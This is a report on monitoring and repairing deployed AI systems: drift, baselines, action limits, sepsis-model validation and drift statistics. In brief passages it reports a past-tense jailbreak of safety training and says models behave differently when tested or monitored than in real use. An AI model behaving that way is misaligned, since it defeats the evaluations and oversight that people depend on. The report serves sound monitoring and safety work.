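# Monitoring and Repairing AI Systems After Deployment

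## Why a tested AI system must still be watched

Monitoring an AI system means measuring it repeatedly after deployment, which is when people begin to use it for real work, even if only in one hospital ward or one branch of a bank. A program might compare this week's inputs with last year's, or a doctor might reread fifty of the system's summaries every month. Finding a fault helps only if someone has the means and the authority to repair it.

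This report covers two broad kinds of AI system. A predictive model takes a case and returns a score or a category, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis or that a borrower will default. A generative system produces text, images or code in response to a request, usually with a large language model. Some generative systems work as agents, which call other software and carry out a task in many steps. Developers test all these systems before launch, but any of them can fail afterwards, sometimes without anyone having changed the software.

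### What tests before launch leave open

A test happens at a chosen time, on chosen cases. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, distinguishes monitoring from testing because monitoring runs continuously, on live data, within the limits of a working service. After launch, people the developers never met supply the inputs, and the model runs alongside databases, servers and other programs that have their own faults.

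Generative systems are also harder to test because the same input can produce different outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this among the main reasons why tests in controlled settings fall short. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 2,000 times, asking the question 200 times in a test has roughly a one in ten chance of producing that answer. A deployed service that receives the question 100,000 times a day will give the dangerous answer about fifty times daily.

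Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evaluation gap" between results before launch and behaviour in the real world. Part of the gap comes from the tests themselves, since a model can often use a shortcut to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Part arises because people use models in more ways than any test designer can foresee. For example, researchers have got round safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. The study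 supports the slightly narrower claim that the usual tests can miss such errors, since the researchers found them with different tests. In their other example, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in actual use, across more than 300,000 medical interactions.

Better tests would close some of this gap, but they may not close all of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and behave differently in the two. Where that happens, a good result on even a carefully designed test is weak evidence of how the model will behave after deployment.

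### Drift, and why the right answer comes late

Even a test that described the system perfectly on launch day would go out of date. Drift is a change over time in the data a system meets, or in the relation between that data and the right answer. To be exact about it, let X stand for the inputs (a patient's age, temperature and symptoms, say) and Y for the right answer (whether the patient has flu). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks pupils' learning, starts from the joint probability of the two:

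$$P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X) = P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

A predictive model tries to estimate P(Y|X), the probability of an answer given the inputs. The kinds of drift differ in which factor changes, P(Y|X) or the probability of the inputs, P(X).

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker than those in the training data, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

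In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of seasonal flu, which looks the same in July as in January but affects fewer people. Suppose a model catches 80% of flu cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a January when 30% of patients have flu, 77% of its flags are right, but in a July when 2% have it, only 14% are right.

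In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Dolin and colleagues name new medical guidelines as one cause. For example, if a guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, the correct diagnosis changes from no to yes for some patients whose readings are the same as before, but the model still answers no. This is probably the hardest kind of drift to deal with, because the relation the model learned has changed and the change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

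Real changes rarely fit just one type. The flu example involves more than one, because when flu becomes rare, the probability that someone with a cough has flu also falls. Researchers also use the terms differently. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, uses "label drift" to mean shifts in the model's own predictions.

The direct way to find out whether drift has done damage is to compare the system's answers with ground truth, meaning the correct answer or actual outcome for each case. Developers have ground truth for their test data, but after deployment it is "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", as Dolin and colleagues put it. A hospital may have to wait 90 days to check a prediction about readmission within 90 days. A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan goes bad, and never learns whether a rejected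 applicant would have repaid. In other cases, someone must pay a specialist to review the case again. Some teams use a substitute outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but substitutes add noise and can become outdated themselves. For generative systems, there is often no single right answer to compare against.

So teams use statistical tests to watch for drift in the inputs and predictions instead, and treat a change there as a sign that performance may have changed. But Leest and colleagues stress that many shifts do no harm and that some failures show no detectable shift. They imagine an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alert shows that page visits from younger users have dropped. The same alert could have any of three causes, each needing a different response. A marketing campaign may be aimed at older shoppers, in which case the engineer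 should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or the data format may have changed unnoticed, in which case someone has to fix the data pipeline.

Averages can also hide problems in a subgroup, which is a part of the affected population that the team measures separately, such as an age group. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of all patients, and accuracy drops from 90% to 70% for that subgroup but stays at 90% for everyone else, overall accuracy drops only to 88%.

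### Who builds, runs and lives with the system

When a hospital buys a tool for predicting sepsis, the company that developed and sells it is the provider, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The people at the company who designed, trained and tested the tool are the original development team, and many of them may be on other projects a year after launch. The maintainers, who keep the tool working after launch, may work for the company, the hospital or a contractor. The affected people are the patients, most of whom never see the tool. These roles can overlap. For example, a bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

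The arrangement splits the knowledge that monitoring needs between the provider and the deployer. The provider knows what went into the training data and which problems came up during development, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. The deployer sees the live cases, and unless it reports them, the provider may not know how customers use the product. Knowledge can also be scattered within one organisation. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often set monitoring rules by their own judgement (a typical rule is "raise an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent") and record them only in chat threads or personal notes. Participants at the workshops behind the NIST report were still asking who should monitor and who is responsible for resolving incidents.

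### From DevOps to MLOps, and what generative systems added

Software companies faced a version of this problem long before they sold AI. One group wrote programs, another ran them, and the two did not share enough of what they knew. DevOps, a set of practices that joins development to operations, took shape around 2008 and 2009. Under DevOps, developers also have to operate what they build. They release small changes often, test them automatically and monitor the running program.

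MLOps, short for machine learning operations, applies DevOps practices to systems that learn from data. Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl (2022), in *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)*, derived nine principles from 27 articles, a review of 11 tools and interviews with eight experts. Automated testing and release come from DevOps. Other practices were added because a model's behaviour depends on data as well as code. Teams version the data and the model as well as the code, retrain the model periodically, and use monitoring results to help decide when to retrain.

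With language models, teams now often change something other than the model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists prompts, the collections of documents from which a system retrieves facts, and the plans by which several agents divide a task. Practitioners call the operation of such systems LLMOps. Among other things, it means that a one-sentence edit to a prompt should get the same record and checks as a new version of the software.

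Agents strain these practices further. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) points out that MLOps and LLMOps both assume bounded behaviour and clear checkpoints, whereas agents change their own internal state as they work and sometimes depart from their original specification. Ordinary error logs also miss many failures. In an example from *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent finishes building a piece of software normally, but the software may still contain bugs or lack what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues propose a practice called AgentOps, with stages for monitoring, detecting anomalies, locating the cause and resolving it. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) describes AgentOps as less mature and less standardised than the practices it extends.

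### Six categories of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote the report NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, partly to give this scattered field a common vocabulary. They sort monitoring into six categories. The difficulties in the right-hand column come from the same report.

| Category | What it asks | A difficulty practitioners face |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Good ground truth to compare against is missing |
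| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Users ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy ones answer |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
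| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | A harm spread over thousands of people may show in no single case |

The categories rest on a literature review and three online workshops in April and May 2025. The NIST team first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers. It also had three language models draft sets from the papers' abstracts, but the prompt suggested about six categories, so the number six probably means little. The workshops included 33 federal specialists, 26 outside specialists and 157 people from a NIST consortium, who proposed their own categories before seeing the draft. (The report elsewhere lists about 200 external experts and over 250 participants in total, though the three sessions add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme and revised the categories, while the literature review grew to 87 papers.

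Rao and colleagues have no separate category for bias. They place a participant's question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others under large-scale impacts, but a team could as easily treat unequal error rates as a functionality problem. Rao and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. Naveed and colleagues, working from a different body of literature, divide the field into data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use. They found that the technical tools were more mature than those for responsible use.

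The six categories are a convenience, and the NIST report's more important finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and how to respond to an anomaly. Some asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. The evidence is the hosts' notes on comments from people who chose to attend, so it cannot show how often deployed systems fail or how many organisations monitor them badly. But practitioners who have looked for trusted methods are reasonable witnesses to whether such methods exist. Dolin and colleagues, writing only about predictive models in health care, reach a similar conclusion, calling existing approaches "often manual, sporadic, and reactive".

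### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring and repair form a cycle that starts before launch. The development team records the system's performance, data and behaviour as a baseline for later comparison. For each important measure, the team also sets an action limit, the value at which a named person must take an action specified in advance. Once the system is in use, automated checks compare new measurements with those limits. For generative systems, a model judge, which is a language model that grades the outputs of another AI system, may do some of the checking. People also review samples on a schedule and read user reports, because automated checks find only what someone thought to measure.

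Either route may reveal a fault or an incident, which is an event in which the system caused harm or nearly did (laws often define it more narrowly). Remediation then begins with containment, which prevents further harm before anyone knows the fault's cause, often by rolling the system back to an earlier version. Repair follows, then proof that the repair works, and redress for the people affected. The repaired system differs from the one the team measured at launch, so it needs a new baseline. Maintainers may be recording the baseline by then, and they can set sensible limits only if the original developers have told them why the old limits were set where they were.

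## Setting the baseline before launch

A baseline should be recorded before launch, because once people act on a system's output, they start to change the outcomes later used to judge it. The practice is far from settled. Participants at the NIST workshops asked "Were performance baselines established?" and wanted "deviation thresholds", which amount to action limits. Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in checking whether a system still works.

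Before launch, a team names the system's purpose and the harms to avoid, chooses measures, freezes a reference dataset, and measures performance on local data. It then sets limits and names the person who will act when each limit is reached.

### Purpose, harms and measures

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, starts from a "critical user journey", which describes who the user is, what they want, and the steps they take to get it. When a doctor uses AI to draft a discharge summary, the main risk is an invented or missing fact. When a member of the public types in symptoms, the main risk is that the system fails to point out one that needs urgent care. The two uses need different measures, even if they rely on the same language model.

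A hypothetical hospital uses a predictive model to warn nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The model scores 10,000 admissions a month, and 500 of those patients deteriorate. It raises 1,600 alerts, at most one per patient, and catches 400 of the 500. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it catches, is therefore 80%, and 25% of its alerts are correct. The monthly harms are 100 patients who deteriorate without a warning and 1,200 alerts that nurses answer for patients who were not going to deteriorate.

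Neither measure is safe to use alone. A team under pressure to raise sensitivity could lower the score threshold for alerts. The model might then catch 450 patients, but it would send 4,500 alerts a month, and 90% of them would be wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being informative once people treat it as a target. The NIST participants named it as a major obstacle, along with the "streetlight effect", the habit of measuring whatever has data readily available. Tracking sensitivity together with the share of alerts that are right would expose a lowered threshold. The streetlight effect is harder to counter because it takes substantial work to find out whether a nurse's visit after an alert helped the patient.

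The team also has to record exactly how it counts true and false alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used two counting methods to evaluate one model on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The model updates each patient's score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Counting by patient, they took the highest score from each stay (or, for patients who developed sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before onset) and found six false alerts for every true one. Counting by prediction, they checked at each hour whether a high score in the previous two hours preceded sepsis in the next eight, and found 24 false alerts for every true one. If a hospital counted by patient at launch and its maintainers counted by prediction a year later, the model would seem to have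 become much worse even if its performance had not changed.

### Why the baseline has to be local

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case for measuring performance locally. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

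*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Perhaps most tellingly, it added little to ordinary care. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all sepsis cases, whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

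Local conditions don't explain the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic disputed the study, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A model can do well on Epic's definition even if it mostly flags patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

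Studies that run the model in several hospitals give better evidence that its performance depends on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists one such study of nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

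Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site, but a given score still doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. At each system's threshold for 60% sensitivity, the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 13% to 26%.

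The 60% sensitivity at Michigan excludes about 30% of its sepsis patients. They were left out because they met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score without one. Counting them as missed would cut sensitivity to about 42%. A hospital that records a baseline should state such exclusions next to the number.

Silent mode, in which the model scores live patients but clinicians don't see the scores, is probably the cleanest way to measure performance locally. The three Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied ran the second version this way, without tuning it. Once clinicians see alerts, the alerts can influence the outcome. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help bring about the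 outcome it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch. They couldn't test both versions silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for care.

At the end of the silent period, the team saves a fixed copy of the inputs, scores and outcomes, along with the model version, alert threshold and outcome definition. A six-month silent period at the hypothetical hospital would include 3,000 patients who deteriorated. Maintainers can later run an updated model on the saved cases to see whether it behaves differently. They can also compare new patients with those in the saved cases to see whether the patient population has changed.

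### How far a number moves by chance

Suppose the invented hospital decides to investigate whenever monthly sensitivity falls below 79%, one point under its baseline. Even if nothing about the model or the patients changes, each month brings a different 500 deteriorating patients, and the share the model catches will vary. The 95% margin on that share is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.035$$

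or 3.5 percentage points. Measured sensitivity will therefore fall between 76.5% and 83.5% in about 95% of months with nothing wrong. A limit at 79% would fire on noise in more than a quarter of months, roughly three times a year, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously.

The baseline also has a margin of error. If it comes from a single month, the difference between that month and a later one has a margin of about 5 points. Six months of baseline data reduce this to about 3.8 points. Margins are wider for subgroups because they contain fewer patients. Control charts make this check routine by plotting each new value against the range expected from chance.

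### The tolerated loss

Some losses are real but too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues allow for this with a tolerated loss, written τ (the Greek letter tau). If M₀ is the baseline performance and M₁ the current performance, the test chooses between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

The team assumes H₀, that the loss is tolerable, until the data make it implausible. Say the hospital sets τ at 5 points. It will then tolerate a sensitivity of 75%, which means 25 more missed patients a month than at launch. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the loss is exactly 5 points, and treats its baseline as exact, the test rejects H₀ only when monthly sensitivity falls below

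$$0.75 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} \approx 0.718$$

or about 72%. In a month at 72%, the model misses 40 more patients than it did at launch.

So the test puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model has got worse. Dolin and colleagues recommend it for showing that performance has held up, but as they write it, it can't quite do that. A month at 74% sensitivity would not trigger the alarm, but it would be little evidence that performance has held up. To show that, the team has to swap the hypotheses and test whether the data rule out a loss of τ or more, which takes a monthly sensitivity above about 78%.

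These two calculations suggest a warning limit at 78% and an action limit at 72%. A monthly result between the two is inconclusive, and someone should look into it. A healthy model would dip below 78% once or twice a year, which is acceptable if each dip leads only to an afternoon of checking. A model whose true sensitivity had dropped to 70% would fall below the action limit in about four months out of five.

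Dolin and colleagues say τ should reflect a clinically meaningful drop, but statistics can't determine how large that is. Each point of sensitivity at the invented hospital is five patients a month, so choosing τ means deciding how many extra missed patients are acceptable before the hospital must step in. The clinicians responsible for those patients should make that decision, ideally with patients' representatives present. Data scientists can tell them how each choice would affect false alarms and delay. The provider's staff know the model best, but they have an interest in a large τ. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) leaves responsibility for authorising and overseeing a tool with the institution that uses it, even when the vendor supplies the documentation. Whoever chooses τ should do so before launch, because it is tempting to widen a limit the model has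 just crossed.

A limit relative to the baseline can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose the hospital records a new baseline after every update, and each version is 4 points worse than the one before. No single drop exceeds a τ of 5 points, but after three updates sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 68%. Dolin and colleagues propose a separate test against a fixed minimum, which would catch this decline.

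### Who acts at each limit

At the invented hospital, reaching a warning limit might prompt the lead maintainer to check the data feed and read a sample of the affected cases.

| Measure | Baseline | Warning limit | Action limit | What happens at the action limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly sensitivity | 80% | Below 78% | Below 72% | The senior doctor responsible for the tool orders extra manual checks that day and decides within a week whether to roll back |
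| Monthly share of alerts that are right | 25% | Below 22% | Below 18% | The same doctor and the lead maintainer review the alert threshold within a week |
| Alerts per day | 53 | Above 75 | Above 100 | The maintainer on call looks for a data fault at once and tells the wards |

The limit of 100 alerts a day is based on how many the nurses can answer. The first row lists manual checks instead of an immediate shutdown because a model that catches 72% of deteriorating patients may still be better than no model. For a different tool, such as one that recommends drug doses, it could be right to shut it down immediately.

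Outsiders can ask to see such a table. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes questions for an organisation's leaders about who monitors the system, which risk thresholds are in place and what would make them shut it down. Some governments require written criteria. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of the Australian government's standard for AI, requires agencies to monitor performance and drift "as per pre-defined metrics" and ensure that operators understand "when, why, and how to intervene". It also tells them to look for gaps in the data, such as a demographic group that isn't using the system. The statement sets no numbers, so an agency could comply with limits too loose to catch anything, although an auditor could object to those limits because they are written down.

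### Fixed and rolling baselines

The frozen dataset is a fixed baseline. A rolling baseline compares the present with the recent past, such as this month with last month. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift detection for e-commerce, used a rolling baseline on one dataset and a fixed baseline on another, where the fixed baseline also reduced computation considerably.

A rolling baseline can hide a slow decline. Suppose the hospital model loses half a point of sensitivity every month. After a year, its sensitivity is down to 74%, and 30 more patients a month deteriorate without a warning. The rolling check would have no real chance of detecting this, because each month is only half a point worse than the one before and the margin on a comparison of two months is about 5 points. By then, the model would be below the fixed baseline's warning limit almost every month. Changing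 the window length helps only partly. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows are better at catching sudden drift but may miss gradual change, while large ones can be more accurate but may miss rapid drift.

Fixed baselines have the opposite weakness, because they become outdated as conditions change. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reported that alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Against a 2019 baseline, alert volumes would have looked abnormal for as long as the surge lasted, and a new data fault during that time could have gone unnoticed. A rolling baseline would have had a better chance of revealing the fault.

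It therefore makes sense to keep both baselines, the rolling one to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to detect accumulated loss. If the data is strongly seasonal, the same month of the previous year is a useful third comparison. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes to the system. This is reasonable as long as the team records who decided on each recalibration and why, and keeps the old baseline on file. Otherwise, it is too easy to recalibrate just to silence an inconvenient alarm.

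### Baselines for generative systems

Because a system that writes text has no single sensitivity to record, its baseline usually comes from grading its answers to a fixed set of prompts against a written rubric. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues grade accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, because an answer can be accurate but dangerous, or accurate and safe but too complicated for a patient to follow. They want clinicians and developers to set the passing thresholds together for each application rather than use a universal cutoff.

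For a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the fixed set might be 200 past patient records, and one rubric item might be whether the summary leaves out an allergy. The team should run the tool on each record several times, since the output varies. It should also have two doctors independently grade the same sample of summaries and record how often they agree. If they disagree on one summary in ten, a later change of two or three points may be due only to a change of grader.

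*A prebill control plane for record integrity*, a proposal for AI-written hospital notes, defines one such measure, the unsupported-statement rate. A reviewer marks each factual statement in a sample of notes as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. The rate is the number of unsupported statements divided by the total of supported and unsupported ones. If a sample of 2,000 statements has 1,900 supported, 40 unsupported and 60 indeterminate, the rate is 40 out of 1,940, or 2.1%. If all 60 indeterminate statements turned out to be unsupported, it would be 5%. The proposal calls for reporting indeterminate statements separately, and the baseline needs that figure too, because reviewers could lower the rate just by marking more statements as indeterminate. When the rate passes a predefined limit or rises steadily from the baseline, the organisation escalates the problem, reviews the configuration,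 narrows what the tool may do or pauses it.

A fixed prompt set can go stale in two ways. Its questions may leak into the training data of a later model, which then scores well without being better, so the team should keep the set private. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also point out that users change how they write prompts as they get used to a system, so the fixed set becomes less like real use over time. A team can account for this by grading a fresh sample of real requests each quarter alongside the old prompts. If scores drop on the old prompts, the system has probably changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model without notice. If they drop only on the fresh requests, people are probably asking for things the team never tested.

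## Continuous automated checks on data and performance

A predictive model's data arrive in stages, and each stage allows a different check. A program can test whether an input is valid within seconds. After a few hundred cases, it can test whether the inputs or scores have drifted and estimate the model's current accuracy. It can measure accuracy only once the outcomes are known. The early checks are fast but only loosely related to harm.

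### Valid inputs

Leest and colleagues separate data validation from drift detection. Drift detection looks for changes in the world, such as an ageing patient population, while data validation looks for faults in the data, such as missing values or a broken pipeline. Validation mostly relies on simple rules. The invented hospital, whose model warns nurses about deteriorating patients, might require every temperature to lie between 25 and 45 °C. If a ward buys thermometers that report in Fahrenheit, the first reading of 98.6 breaks the rule. Other rules apply to a whole day's records. For example, the hospital might require that no more than 5% of patients lack a blood pressure reading.

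The hospital also has to decide what happens when a record fails a check. Some software replaces missing values with averages, so a broken feed can produce ordinary-looking scores for very ill patients. Withholding the score and telling the ward is usually safer.

A value can pass every rule and still lead the model to a wrong prediction. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit records for its advertising, every applicant gains an enquiry. The model then scores many of them as riskier, although nothing about them has changed. A drift test would probably detect the shift, but someone would have to investigate to find the cause.

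### Drift in inputs and scores

A lender that defines default as three missed payments within 12 months has to wait a year to see how good its predictions were. In the meantime, banks test whether their current customers still resemble the people in the development data. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts people into bands and compares the share in each band with the share at baseline:

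$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here e is the expected share, from the baseline, and a is the actual share now. Suppose the hospital sorts its patients into low, middle and high scores. The shares were 50%, 30% and 20% at baseline, and this month they are 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

$$(0.4-0.5)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} + (0.3-0.3)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + (0.3-0.2)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.063$$

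By convention, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces this threshold to a 1994 book on credit scoring, which also suggested that a PSI above 0.25 might mean rebuilding the model. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. Under either version, the hospital would do nothing, even though the number of high-scoring patients has risen from 2,000 to 3,000 a month.

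These fixed lines also don't account for sample size. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bands and n is the number of people. For the hospital's three bands and 10,000 patients, that average is 0.0002, so a PSI of 0.063 is far more than chance would produce. For 50 borrowers in ten bands, it is 0.18, which is above the lower line. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, samples of 50 from an unchanged population crossed 0.25 about 24% of the time. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) found the same problem when it simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift. With a limit of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days when there were 200.

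Potgieter and colleagues also object that the index rarely crosses the 0.25 line in large samples after a moderate shift. This is less clearly a fault, because the shift they simulated had a true index of 0.1, and a precise measurement should stay below 0.25. Their replacement test checks whether any band's share has moved by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand, such as 5 percentage points, and adjusts its limits for sample size. This applies the idea of the tolerated loss τ to inputs. At the hospital, two bands have moved by 10 points.

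The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of a numeric variable, such as age, at baseline and now, without grouping values into bands. For every value, it calculates the share of patients at or below that value in each sample. The result is the largest difference between the two shares. If 50% of patients were 65 or younger at baseline and 40% are now, the result is at least 0.10. With 370 patients in each sample, a difference of 0.10 would be just significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, a difference of 0.006 would be significant, though few hospitals would care about a change that small. Dolin and colleagues recommend the test for general use with moderate sample sizes.

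Because the KS test checks one variable at a time, it can miss a change in how variables combine. For example, if fast pulses used to be more common in young patients and are now more common in old ones, the overall distributions of age and pulse may not have changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead. It uses a formula called a kernel to measure how similar two records are, then averages the similarity for pairs within the baseline sample, pairs within the current sample, and mixed pairs with one record from each. If the mixed pairs are less similar on average than the others, the two samples probably come from different populations. To test whether the difference could be chance, the software shuffles the records between the two samples hundreds of times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.

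MMD suits images and other data with many dimensions, but it depends on a good choice of kernel. Singh shifted one variable, age, by up to 20 years in a table of 14 variables. MMD with default settings almost never detected the change, while the KS test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. A hospital might therefore use KS tests for a few important measurements and MMD for its X-rays.

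### Estimating performance before the outcomes arrive

Under certain assumptions, a team can go further and estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases. Take the earlier flu model, which catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If a share π of patients has flu, the model will flag a share of

$$0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)$$

In a week when the model flags 17% of patients, π, the share of patients with flu, must be 10%, so about 47% of the flags are correct. This is the simplest case of black box shift estimation, which Dolin and colleagues suggest for measuring label shift. It assumes that patients with and without flu each look the way they did at baseline. If a new cold virus resembles flu and only 2% of patients have flu, the model might still flag 17% of patients. The method would again give an estimate of 47%, but only 9% of the flags would be correct.

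Another approach relies on the model's own confidence. If the hospital's 1,600 monthly alerts carry an average predicted risk of 25%, the team can expect 400 of those patients to deteriorate. This method is weakest against concept drift. If a better treatment cut the true number to 320, for example, the estimate would stay at 400 until someone recalibrated the model.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, describe the general problem that a shift can change either the substitute measure or the errors without changing the other. They also trained a second model to predict a chest X-ray model's errors on each image, but it explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in those errors. They had little data to train the second model, so they don't present this as a fair test of the approach, but many hospitals would have the same difficulty.

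An estimate like this is probably best used to decide when to pay for ground-truth labels. If estimated accuracy falls, the hospital can ask doctors to review a few hundred recent cases now instead of at the end of the quarter. Dolin and colleagues propose choosing the cases where the model is least certain, because it is more likely to be wrong on them. A team that does this has to correct for the selection when it calculates overall accuracy, or the model will look worse than it is.

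### Measuring performance with a CUSUM chart

Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can compare each week's performance with a limit. It has about 115 deteriorating patients a week, so a baseline sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. A three-sigma rule triggers an alarm when a week's sensitivity is more than three standard errors from the baseline, which on the low side means below about 69%. If true sensitivity drops to 76%, most weeks will stay well above that limit.

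A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954, adds up small shortfalls from week to week. To detect a fall, the hospital calculates

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{\mu_0 - x_t}{\sigma_0} - k\right)$$

where x is this week's sensitivity, μ₀ is the baseline of 80% and σ₀ is the standard error. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from adding up. People usually set it to half the size of the shift they want to catch, measured in standard errors.

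A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 76% is about 1.07 standard errors, so k = 0.5 is a sensible choice, with h = 5. If sensitivity were exactly 76% every week, the sum would grow by 0.57 a week and pass 5 in the ninth week. Actual weekly results vary, so the delay does too. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives average delays for these settings. The table converts the chapter's shifts into points of sensitivity.

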